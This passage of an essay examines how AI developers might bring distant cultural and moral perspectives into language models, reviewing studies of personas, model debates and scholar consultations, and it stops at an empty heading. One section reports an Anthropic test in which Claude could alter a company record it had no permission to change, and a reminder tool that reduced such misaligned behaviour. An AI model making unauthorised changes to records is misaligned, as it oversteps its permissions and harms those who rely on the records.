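Training a model on text in a given language also does not guarantee that it will reason as speakers of that language do. Farid and colleagues traced phrases in the answers of one model, OLMo-2-32B, back to its training data. Among matches whose source page they could identify, the page was in the same language as the answer for 97% of English matches, 89% of Chinese ones and 85% of Spanish ones. The model copied only about 3% of the words in its English answers directly from training text. These matches suggest that a model can draw on Chinese pages without reasoning as Chinese speakers do, though they do not prove that a page influenced an answer, and OLMo-2 learned mainly from English.

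### Repeating an instruction and acting on it

Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, compared ways of phrasing an ethical instruction. In each simulation, ten copies of a model talked as a group for 16 turns while an automated facilitator applied growing pressure, from harmless topics to sexual remarks, shaming and threats of exclusion. The copies could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue. Fukui ran more than 600 simulations in Japanese and English with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under four main conditions:

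- no ethical instruction;
- short rules, such as not pressuring other members;
- similar rules with a reason for each;
- a virtue description, which told the model that it was thoughtful and empathetic and should trust its own judgment.

Fukui's main measure is a "dissociation" score, which rises with private monologue and protective remarks and falls with sexual remarks. Fukui interprets a high score as a gap between what a model works through privately and how it behaves in public. Compared with no instruction, short rules raised Llama's score in Japanese by 0.80 standard deviations, and the virtue description raised it by 0.63. Adding reasons lowered the score by 0.68 compared with the short rules.

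Llama did not show this pattern in English, and the other three models did not show it in either language. None of the 18 tests on those three models was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The Llama figures come from simulations that Fukui had already run for an earlier study, so they are not independent confirmation. A developer who found that reasons work better than bare rules for one model would therefore have little basis for expecting the same of another.

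Fukui also measured how much of an instruction's wording reappeared in a model's output. When the English instruction gave reasons, the overlap was 0.55 for GPT-4o mini and 0.50 for Sonnet 4.5. Yet across the English conditions, GPT-4o mini averaged 4 phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "from her perspective", while Sonnet averaged about 44. Sonnet wrote much more, but it still used these phrases about four times as often per thousand characters. Across all models and conditions, Fukui found no clear relationship between repeating an instruction and deliberating.

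This gives some support for treating vocabulary separately from reasons, but Fukui's measure of deliberation also counts words, and a model can write "from her perspective" without considering anyone's perspective. The simulations also measured how the copies behaved in a group, so they can't show whether any of the instructions would change a moral verdict.

### Rewarding a model for arguing well

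If models name theories without using them, rewarding them for good arguments might help. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model had to argue each dilemma from five positions: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. The researchers acknowledge that all five come from Western philosophy.

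For each dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight answers and then picked the better-argued answer in each pair. Training made it more likely to produce answers like the winners. The researchers then tested it on other moral questions.

The training made the model more decisive. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous cases changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. The share of indirect, hedged replies to personal advice questions fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

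Its confidence increased, but its judgment did not improve. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. When a larger model scored the same replies, the increase was 4.3 percentage points. It sided with whoever was telling the story, even when the other party told it, about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

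De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will take its premises from the easiest source, usually the user's question. If Maria's friend describes her father as manipulative, such a model may build a confident argument on that description without checking whether it is fair. It might treat a developer's added text about filial duty the same way. If so, a change in its verdict after the text was added would be poor evidence that the model had weighed the text.

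The wording of the arguments changed more than their philosophy. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common under all five theories, while Kantian terms in answers that argued from Kant fell from 21.9 to 18.9 per thousand words. The model had learned a firm tone that it could use for any theory. The experiment used one small model in English and trained each version only once, so it is unknown whether larger models would respond the same way.

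### Theories from outside the West

The experiments described so far add theories that already dominate English-language moral philosophy, or add no theory at all. Other recent work draws on a similar range. *OMIT the Action* (2026) studies when models prefer inaction, using a panel of five personas based on Bentham, Kant, Aristotle, the care ethicist Nel Noddings and Scanlon. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses five theories, two of which base morality on agreement. A utilitarian argument may change a model's verdict, but it is unlikely to expose an assumption that utilitarians and Kantians share.

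Very few studies seem to have given a model Ubuntu, Confucian, Buddhist or Islamic arguments and compared its verdicts with the ones it reaches by default. One of the closest, *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (2024), gave models dilemmas from several traditions, including one connected with Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become fully human through their relations with others. But it didn't give them the tradition's arguments, so it measured their default verdicts.

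Work on Islam has focused on what models know. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tests knowledge of Islamic sources, mainly from the Sunni tradition, and *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests knowledge and reasoning across schools of Islamic law. A model needs such knowledge to use an Islamic argument well. But it could accurately describe several schools' rulings on supporting parents and still give Maria's friend the same advice it would have given without considering them.

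To test this directly, researchers could ask a model the friend's question many times in several wordings, record its usual advice, and then add a Confucian argument for moving home. Other runs would instead add an irrelevant text of the same length or a familiar Western argument for the same conclusion. If both arguments changed the advice equally often, the Confucian one might have worked only because it recommended moving home. A further run could add a deliberately bad argument for moving home, to check whether any argument for it would change the advice. Someone who knows the Confucian tradition well would have to write the Confucian argument, because a model's version could be biased toward the view the test is meant to challenge.

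## Can a model speak for distant cultures itself?

A developer who needs a Confucian argument could ask the model for one instead of consulting a Confucian scholar. The model's training text includes more Confucian writing than most people will ever read, and a good deal from other traditions that left texts. If that is enough, the model could act as the distant onlooker itself.

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, explored this idea as a remedy for three weaknesses in Smith's imagined spectator: it shares the biases of the society around it, there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and nobody can tell in advance whether its advice is justified. A machine that had learned from far more varied circumstances than one person meets in a lifetime might help with the bias, and also with the procedure, since people know how to question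 a program. It wouldn't help with justification, because if the machine disagreed with a person's conscience, the person might be unable to tell which was right, even with a full explanation of how the machine reached its answer.

Tomczak also warns that an AI with no knowledge from outside our society could not be a meaningful spectator, and could amplify people's moral errors. People should therefore be able to challenge it, and should use it as a second opinion where they already know their judgment is weak. That last condition is awkward, because parochial people usually don't know where their judgment is weak. The Athenians, for example, saw no need for a second opinion on their treatment of newborns.

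Whether a model is distant also depends on who is listening. If Maria has never come across the idea that being someone's child creates duties, a model that explains it gives her a perspective from outside her upbringing. But a developer who uses what a model says on behalf of a distant culture to correct that same model is roughly in the position of Aristotle imagining what a foreigner would think of Greek customs.

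### The view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) presents a more ambitious version of this hope. Neuman suggests that a language model might reach impartiality by accumulating identities, whereas Rawls tried to reach it by removing them behind the veil of ignorance. A model has no inherited wealth, nationality or childhood, and it loses nothing when taxes rise, yet it has learned from the arguments of rich and poor, colonizer and colonized. Neuman calls this possible standpoint a "view from everywhere", a play on Nagel's "view from nowhere".

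Neuman presents this as a hypothesis, and gives four rival explanations for why a model's moral answers might sound impartial:

- **Rawlsian abstraction.** The model really does reason in a way that ignores irrelevant identities, protects basic liberties and attends to the worst off.
- **Corpus averaging.** It produces a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text.
- **Dominant discourse.** It reproduces the norms of educated, English-language, professional institutions, which write a large share of that text.
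- **Alignment-induced universalism.** Later training rewarded it for talking about safety, fairness and inclusion.

All four could lead to the same paragraph about fairness, so Neuman proposes experiments to tell them apart. A researcher would ask a model a question about justice, first giving it no identity, then having it answer as a rich or poor person, then not telling it which position it will occupy. In one version of the last condition, the model would have an equal chance of being anyone. The economist John Harsanyi showed that someone who maximizes expected welfare in that situation ends up a utilitarian. A model that still gave priority to the worst off would therefore be doing something closer to what Rawls described.

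Other trials would use invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes, health and opportunities. If a model's decision changed only when familiar group names replaced the invented ones, the model would be responding to the names. Neuman also suggests comparing models before and after the later stages of training.

Neuman does not seem to have run these experiments yet. In the abstract, Neuman announces data comparing people, base models and finished models on moral dilemmas, but the draft contains no results and is presented as a research programme. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, 2025), eight models from different companies answered questions about their ethics and responded to five classic dilemmas. Their judgments broadly agreed and typically stressed minimizing harm and being fair, which any of the four explanations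 would predict.

Russo and colleagues' finding that models invoke autonomy about four times as often as people do is slightly more informative. It is easier to explain by dominant discourse or later training than by averaging across the corpus, but the people in the comparison were Reddit commenters, who poorly represent everyone whose writing is in the corpus.

Even an accurate average would fall short of what Sen had in mind. In the example of the covered coin, averaging the two people's estimates would waste what one of them had seen. Blending every position in a model's training text would likewise skip the step of deciding which position gives the better view.

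### Three levels of imitation

A developer can give a model a cultural persona, which is an instruction to answer as a person from a given culture instead of giving its default answer. For example, Maria's friend might ask a model to reply as a retired teacher from Guangzhou. Neuman distinguishes three levels at which such a persona might succeed.

In lexical mimicry, the reply uses recognizable words and stories, perhaps about ancestors and filial duty. In attitudinal mimicry, many such replies would match survey averages, so the persona would recommend moving home about as often as retired teachers in Guangzhou do. Structural reconstruction requires much more, because the replies would also have to reproduce how those teachers weigh one duty against another, what they disagree about among themselves, and how their answers change with the details, such as whether the daughter sends money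 every month or has a brother who lives nearby.

Neuman thinks only structural reconstruction would justify treating personas as serious simulations of moral reasoning. A good test is to combine identities that suggest different answers, such as a poor conservative or a religious progressive, because the model can't then answer from a single stereotype. A proper test also requires giving the same dilemmas to real people with those identities.

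### A debate among five personas

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to have a model supply the perspectives of several cultures at once. Its method needs no extra training.

1. Five copies of one model each receive a persona: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student in Guangzhou, a community health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each persona comes with a list of values. The student's include filial piety and saving face, and the engineer's include dharma and karma.
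2. Each copy answers the question from its persona's point of view, without seeing the other answers.
3. Each copy reads the other four answers and revises its own. The instruction tells it to look for common ground and "maximize overall agreement".
4. A summary model merges the five revised answers into one.

Tan and colleagues call the third step "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences", but their printed instruction for it covers only the common ground.

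Tan and colleagues tested the method on CEBiasBench, their own set of 100 questions each in English and Chinese about food, festivals, manners, daily habits and customs. Other models judged whether each answer leaned toward a particular culture or showed no bias. When GPT-4o answered in English, the average share of unbiased answers across eight judges rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. The researchers also had a panel of judges with their own cultural personas vote on each answer, and by that measure the share rose from 69% to 86%.

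| Judge | Direct answer | After the debate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 93.9% | +33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0% | 77.0% | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 88.0% | +15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 54.0% | +13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 11.0% | +1.0 |
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 17.0% | 0 |
| GLM4-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 21.0% | −9.0 |
| Average of the eight | 47.6% | 57.6% | +10.0 |
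| Vote of persona judges | 69.0% | 86.0% | +17.0 |

The judges apply different standards for bias. GLM4 detected almost none anywhere, Llama detected it nearly everywhere, and DeepSeek-R1 rated the answers as more biased after the debate. The largest improvement came from GPT-4o judging its own answers. Without that judge, the average improvement falls from 10 points to 6.6.

The vote was meant to fix this problem, but the same model, GPT-4o, wrote the answers, played the five cultures and, with different personas, cast the votes. Ties count as "no bias", and Tan and colleagues don't report how many there were. They also ran each test only once.

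A bigger problem is that the judges may have been rewarding vagueness. One question asks what people usually eat for breakfast. GPT-4o on its own answered eggs, toast or cereal, which a judge marked as Western. After the debate, the answer was "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm drink. That answer doesn't favor any culture, but a reader learns almost nothing about breakfast from it. Tan and colleagues checked that the answers remained informative by counting distinct content words per 100 characters, and the debate scored highest. But this measure doesn't detect vagueness, since "staple", "carbohydrate" and "flavorful" all count as content words.

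In another published example, however, the debate added mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge, both of which the direct answers had left out.

Tan and colleagues removed parts of the method and found that much of the improvement depended on the instruction to agree. The full method scored 80% with Qwen3-32B as judge. Five personas without the instruction scored 61%, about the same as a single persona (60%), and five copies with the instruction but no personas scored 59%. A third round of debate lowered the score to 64%, which they think happened because too much revision removes useful detail.

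The method would probably start well for Maria's friend, with the planner in Amsterdam telling her to keep her job and the student in Guangzhou telling her to go home. But the instruction to maximize agreement might then produce a summary saying that adult children should balance their own lives with making sure their parents have support. That answer doesn't favor any culture, but it omits the student's claim that a daughter's duty comes first, which was the reason for consulting him. Open impartiality requires keeping that claim distinct long enough for someone to examine it.

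### Does asking in Chinese help?

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could correct a Western lean just by asking in Chinese. With GPT-4o as judge, 40% of GPT-4o's direct answers in English leaned Western and none leaned East Asian. In Chinese, 8% leaned Western and 38% leaned East Asian. They conclude that changing the language shifts the bias but doesn't remove it.

The direction of this shift looks solid, since every judge except GLM4 rated more answers as East Asian in Chinese than in English. Its size is less certain, because DeepSeek-R1 still rated more of the same Chinese answers as leaning Western (37%) than East Asian (21%).

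Some of this may also not be bias. Someone who asks in Chinese what people usually eat for breakfast probably wants to know about Chinese speakers, so an answer about rice porridge seems reasonable. And customs are much easier to learn from text than moral judgments are. Farid and colleagues tested models on moral dilemmas and found little sign that models adopt the values of the people whose language they are using.

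### Debates without personas

Debate between models can help when the question has a known answer. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, two small models each decided whether a character's behaviour fit the local norm, broke it or did neither. They then commented on each other's decisions and decided again. If they still disagreed, a larger model made the final decision.

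Across 21 pairs of models, accuracy averaged about 67% for the models alone and 76.3% with debate. Accuracy also became slightly more even across cultural groups. On a measure where 1 means a group does as well as the English-speaking countries, the average rose from 0.960 to 0.972. The larger model scored 79.2% alone, so anyone who could run it had little reason to set up the debate. But Ki and colleagues point out that the small models' own answers also improved.

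But the models gained more from people's knowledge of the culture than from debating each other. The prompt stated the relevant local norm, taken from a reference work based on interviews with community members. Without the norm, the seven small models averaged about 49%. Adding it raised the average to 67%, a gain of 18 points, about twice the 9 points that debate then added. The task was to apply a norm, so the results can't show whether debate helps a model judge whether a norm is good.

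A debate's format can greatly affect its outcome on contested moral questions. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 dilemmas from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. In one format, the models answered at the same time and could revise after seeing each other's verdicts. In the other, they answered in turn, and each could see the verdicts given before its own.

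Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were all instructed not to change a verdict just for the sake of consensus. In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, however, GPT-4.1 conformed the most of the three. It agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases when Claude went first, whereas Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

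A debate's verdict may therefore depend more on the order in which the models speak than on their arguments. The models in this study are old and none had a cultural persona, but a developer who used personas could check for the same effect by running the debate in several orders.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tracked the values each model appealed to. GPT-4.1 favoured personal autonomy, boundaries and honesty. When Claude or Gemini changed a verdict after debating GPT-4.1, they often also took up its values of personal liberty. If Maria's friend had let these models discuss her case, the discussion could easily have spread the emphasis on autonomy that she wanted someone to question.

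### Do personas keep the differences between cultures?

A persona debate can bring in distant views only if the personas hold different ones. The broadest evidence on whether they do comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*. They gave 18 models personas from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and asked each one 223 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs and priorities. They then measured how far apart the five sets of answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

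The most common human answers in the five countries were 44.07 apart. The most varied model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36.12. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from spring 2026, reached 25.06 and 28.44. Newer models were rarely the most varied in their family. Some of the models' spread is noise, because sampling randomness alone produced distances between 7 and 15.

The human figure may be somewhat inflated because it uses only the most common answer in each country. Two countries that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions therefore count as fully disagreeing. But the gap is large, and it persisted when Xu and colleagues changed the set of countries or added more personas. Using different models for different personas raised the highest score by less than 2 points.

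Xu and colleagues also showed each persona the others' answers before it gave its own. Each persona became slightly more like the people of its country, but the group drifted toward consensus, and further rounds didn't restore the lost variety. Tan and colleagues' method likewise shows personas one another's answers, and then asks them to agree.

In an earlier study, *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave six openly available models personas from 19 countries and a questionnaire specifically about morality, with 36 statements such as "obedience to parents is an important virtue". Münker concludes that the models understate moral differences and represent Western countries better than others.

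The paper's tables support only part of this. One model, Mistral 7B, gave statistically indistinguishable answers for the different countries on 34 of the 36 statements. But three of the other five models gave statistically distinguishable answers on at least 32. Detectable differences can still be too small, so these three models may have understated how much the countries differ, but they didn't treat them as interchangeable.

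The claim about Western countries is weaker. The average distance from human answers was about 1.57 for the European countries and 1.42 for the African ones, so the African personas were slightly closer. Japan was the worst by far, at 2.97. These distances may be unreliable, because Münker describes them as mean differences on a scale from 1 to 5, and several are greater than 4, the largest difference possible on that scale.

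Personas can also exaggerate the differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, used four fairly small models to simulate 300 respondents per country, then compared the differences between the simulated countries with those between the real ones. When the prompt gave only the respondent's country, the differences were between 184% and 501% of the human level. When the prompt gave a detailed life story, they fell to between 14% and 59%. The detailed personas usually came closest to the real answers when each country was checked separately, so a developer who checked only that would have picked the method that most understated the differences between countries. Chae and colleagues drew these personas' traits from a fixed list that they had not adapted to each country, which may have contributed to this result.

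This seems to conflict with what Xu and colleagues found, since their personas also consisted of little more than a cultural identity. But the two studies use different measures, so both results could be true of the same model. Suppose the most common answer to a ten-point question is 3 in one country and 9 in another, but opinions in both vary enough that the two sets of answers overlap. A model answers 6 every time for the first country and 7 every time for the second. Xu and colleagues' measure would show flattening, because the typical answers are one point apart instead of six. Chae and colleagues' measure depends on how much the two sets of answers overlap, not on how far apart they are. It would show exaggeration, because the model's answers don't overlap at all, while people's answers do.

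If something like this is happening, personas differ too little between cultures and show no disagreement within a culture. The missing disagreement may matter more for moral reflection. Many people in Guangzhou think a daughter should keep her job, and their reasons may be more useful to Maria's friend than the expected answer about filial duty, because these people have felt that duty and decided against it. A persona that always gives the typical answer leaves them out. Neuman's structural reconstruction would have to include them, and none of these studies comes close to showing that it does.

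### What a simulated voice can stand in for

How much these faults matter depends on what Maria takes from the persona. If a persona's answer contains the principle that being someone's child creates duties of care, she can test it against her own judgments, and it doesn't matter who thought of it or whether the persona was a caricature. The answer may also raise a factual question she can look up, such as how lonely people are in paid care. Neuman suggests that policymakers could use simulations similarly, to anticipate objections and notice who might be made worse off.

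A moral judgment is different. When the man from the village told Maria that a son who pays for a carer but never visits has failed his father, the remark carried weight partly because he had lived among such families and really believed it. If a persona generates the same sentence, Maria learns only that the sentence is plausible, not that anyone holds the view or what living by it is like. In the invented example with ten judgments, it would be a mistake to count the persona's sentence until she had found people who agree with it. Otherwise a developer could generate enough distant judgments to reach any conclusion.

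A persona also cannot reliably correct her when she misunderstands another tradition. A person from that tradition can object if she restates it in her own terms, which was Mei's worry. But the model may have learned the tradition from outsiders who had already restated it, so the persona may well accept her version.

Simulating people's views also doesn't give them a say. A good enough simulation might one day have what Sen calls enlightenment relevance, but it can't meet a claim of membership, because a community that has not spoken has not taken part, however accurately a model predicts its answer. Neuman calls consulting a model in place of the people affected "technocratic ventriloquism". *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which aims to improve such simulations, also warns against using them as substitutes for participatory research or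 public consultation.

A developer who still wants to use personas could ask a few people from the tradition to write their own argument before they see the model's, and then mark what the model got wrong or left out. This takes more work than writing a prompt, but it would catch a persona that merely used the right vocabulary.

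## Who chooses which perspectives are heard?

A developer who wants people from distant traditions to write their own arguments has to decide which traditions to approach and whom to ask in each. The most extensive recent example is a series of meetings that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has held with religious and philosophical thinkers since autumn 2025.

### Anthropic's meetings

In a May 2026 post, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic said it had spoken with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it did not list. It wanted Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor" rather than align with any one tradition. It also wanted to hear what the people it consulted thought about "how good character actually forms". Anthropic hopes the conversations will inform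 Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviours it tests for.

This aim only partly overlaps with open impartiality. A developer could ask a Confucian scholar how people become reliably good, or whether Maria's friend should move home. The first answer could help the developer instil any values, including parochial ones, while the second could show the developer that its own values are parochial.

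Much of the detail about Anthropic's meetings with scholars comes from journalists and participants. According to The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025, and the company has since brought in dozens of scholars from around the world. Many had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering the company's unpublished research. Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships on technology and human flourishing, counts more than a dozen meetings.

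The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) reported that about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business attended a two-day meeting in late March. They discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and whether it could be a "child of God". According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Greg Cootsona, who directs the organisation AI and Faith, came after getting an email. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green heard about the meeting through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants.

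All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post thought that Anthropic sincerely wanted outside views, though Green said some guests had at first suspected it was looking for political allies. Green also told Scientific American that his group wondered what to do with the information it now had. In the same article, the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz doubts that asking whether executives mean what they say is useful, and would look instead at their conduct and business incentives. Sincerity matters even less for the choice of guests, because a sincere host can still invite people who share the host's views.

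The sharpest criticism from a guest comes from *The Coming Flood* (Kadous, 2026). Kadous, a Muslim who attended a two-day meeting that spring, found the constitution very Western and focused on the individual. It said little about community or faith, and mentioned neither Ubuntu nor the ummah, the worldwide community of Muslims. Outsiders are useful for noticing this kind of omission. This one resembles the heavy reliance on autonomy that Russo and colleagues measured in other models. Kadous did not know whether Anthropic would respond.

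According to The New York Times, the meetings were also meant to raise the possibility that AI models are conscious. Many of the 20 thinkers the newspaper interviewed arrived sceptical and left ready to take the idea seriously, and at least a few were converted. The host had spent two days showing the guests its own evidence, so they were no longer independent onlookers on that question, though they may have been right to change their minds.

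### A tool that reminds the model of its commitments

Anthropic has described one result of the meetings. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants kept returning to how a mentor or sponsor can serve as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their own values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments.

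Suppose Claude is working through a company's accounts and could finish sooner by altering a record it has no permission to change. It can call the tool, read the reminder and then decide. Anthropic reports that Claude tended to call the tool right before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests. They gave no figures, and they do not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. They could find out by having the tool return irrelevant text of the same length in some runs.

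The tool changed what Claude did in these tests, but its reminder contained commitments Claude already held rather than another culture's moral judgment. If those commitments give too much weight to autonomy, the tool will help Claude overweight it more consistently. In Smith's terms, the tool wakes "the man within", whereas a real outsider might have disagreed with him. A developer could come closer to Smith's outsider by having people from a distant tradition write the reminders.

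### Is a religion the right unit?

A company that invites "religious groups" has already chosen a way to divide up the world's moral thought. In an October Associated Press article, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Fauria (2026) collected several scholars' objections to this.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a rule book. That picture comes from religions based on scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company looking for principles will favour traditions whose followers state their ethics that way, and distort traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. A family might express what it owes its dead and its elderly through meals, visits and rites at a grave. Asked for the rule behind these practices, a son might say "respect your parents", which Maria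 already believes. Anthropic's question about how character forms is less open to this objection than a request for rules would be, because it invites people to describe practices.

In *The Invention of World Religions*, Tomoko Masuzawa questions the categories themselves. Before European scholars arrived, the people who practised what is now called Buddhism or Hinduism did not regard it as a clearly bounded tradition. A list with one guest from each world religion can therefore seem to represent humanity while relying on divisions made by Western academics. The categories are still of some use, because hundreds of millions of people now call themselves Hindus. But a developer has no reason to assume that one Hindu guest represents everything the word "Hindu" covers.

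Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar and member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, worries about how AI combines perspectives once it has gathered them. A living tradition can absorb outside ideas organically, but AI, in Carozza's view, often "throws it all together", so that each tradition loses its defining features and the mixture drifts toward the middle or toward Western religion. The persona debate run by Tan and colleagues shows how this can happen. It turned several cultures' breakfasts into "a staple carbohydrate".

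### A weighted average of humanity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed something close to what Carozza fears. Fauria reports that in 2025 Altman said ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Someone would still have to choose among perspectives by deciding how much weight each one gets.

In an invented example, three communities differ over whether Maria's friend should move home.

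| Community | Adults | Chatbot users | Say she should move home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 5 million | 20% |
| B | 30 million | 3 million | 40% |
| C | 60 million | 2 million | 80% |

The same opinions produce different majorities depending on how they are weighted. If every adult counts equally, 62% say she should go. The figure is 47% if each community counts equally and 38% if only the chatbot's users count.

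A model that has learned from many traditions also chooses how to reconcile their claims each time it answers. Cosmos Institute points out that this happens internally, before the user sees anything. The friend would not know whether the model had rejected a Confucian argument or never considered one.

### Asking the public

Developers have also tried surveys, which give less power to whoever invites the participants. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a model on it. This constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. The model showed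 less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

The organisers left out statements that divided the two main groups of opinion. One such statement put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, which is close to what Maria and her critic disagree about. Requiring consensus protects a constitution from one faction's views, but it also removes the judgments most likely to challenge the views participants share. Religious groups that seek common principles for AI face the same difficulty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in a roundtable of faith groups and technology companies: "Religious communities see priorities differently."

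Collective Constitutional AI had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer one, which its in-house philosopher Amanda Askell and other employees wrote with advice from outside experts.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that covered more countries. The company asked over 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it intends. The participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public input.

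Participants had to read English, which excluded many of the people whose views are covered worst by mostly English training text. Their agreement with the Model Spec is therefore weak evidence that people with moral perspectives far from its authors' would agree. OpenAI also set the questions, basing them on principles in its own document that people could plausibly see as matters of opinion, so moral issues that the document overlooked were unlikely to come up.

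In follow-up work with the same questions, OpenAI let participants add their own criteria for a good answer and rate each from −10 to 10. But nobody else saw the criteria a participant added. If one had written "the answer should ask what her father wants", the others could not have supported it or realised that they had not considered him.

### Rules for choosing

A developer could choose perspectives by population, by who is affected, by who has suffered exclusion, by expertise, or by distance from the model's starting point. Each rule would select a very different group of people.

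Allocating seats by population is the easiest approach to defend in public. The Pew Research Center estimates that in 2020 about 29% of people were Christian, 26% Muslim, 24% without a religion, 15% Hindu and 4% Buddhist. On a panel of 100, everyone else, including all Jews, Sikhs, Bahá'ís and followers of indigenous religions, would share two seats. Such a panel would be good at estimating what most people think. It would be worse at finding arguments new to the developer, because a 29th Christian probably wouldn't add one, while a member of a small tradition might.

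If the developer instead invites those affected, it relies on what Sen calls membership entitlement. Kadous estimates that Claude has about 18 million users a month, all of whom would qualify. So would the friend's father, who may never use a chatbot but will be affected by the advice his daughter gets from one. This rule suits decisions about what a model may do to people. How well it finds blind spots depends on who the users are, since users from the communities that wrote most of the training text will share many of the model's assumptions.

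A developer could choose perspectives by past exclusion, which would bring in people whose views are scarce in writing because others kept them out of schools, publishing or public office. A widow in rural India who never learned to read, for example, has probably left no text for a model to learn from. But people also exclude views for good reasons. Defenders of slavery could claim exclusion too, because no respectable publisher will print them. The developer therefore has to decide which exclusions were unjust, using the values it already has.

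Anthropic has mostly chosen people for their expertise. A scholar who has spent decades on Confucian texts can object when a developer restates filial duty in the developer's own terms, which a survey respondent has no chance to do. But experts on a tradition can differ greatly from most of its members. The people who have spoken publicly about the March meeting include academics at Notre Dame, Santa Clara and California State universities, and they may have more in common with Anthropic's researchers than with a congregation in Lagos.

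The remaining rule, distance, comes closest to Sen's purpose and to what he calls enlightenment relevance. A developer can measure distance by conclusion, looking for people who reject the model's usual verdict, or by origin, looking for traditions that did little to shape the model. Origin is the better measure, because someone who grew up next door to Maria can disagree with her about everything without having any experience she lacks. And if a tradition with a separate history reaches Maria's conclusion, that agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, and a developer who invited only dissenters would miss it. But the rule would admit cruel and foolish views as readily as wise ones.

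Whether a perspective counts as distant also depends on whether the developer compares it with the model's training text or with the views of its own staff. Christianity has influenced European and American writing for centuries, so Anthropic's decision to begin with Christians looks odd if the comparison is with the training text. It makes more sense if the comparison is with the company's staff. The Washington Post notes that some of Anthropic's leaders are associated with effective altruism, a largely secular movement, and one participant thought the meeting came partly from a belief that secular frameworks might not be enough.

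A developer can use more than one rule for choosing perspectives. Choosing people for their distance and expertise seems best for discovering what a model has missed. The people affected by the model, who may be a different group, have a stronger claim to decide what it should do about what it missed.

### Can a skewed chooser choose well?

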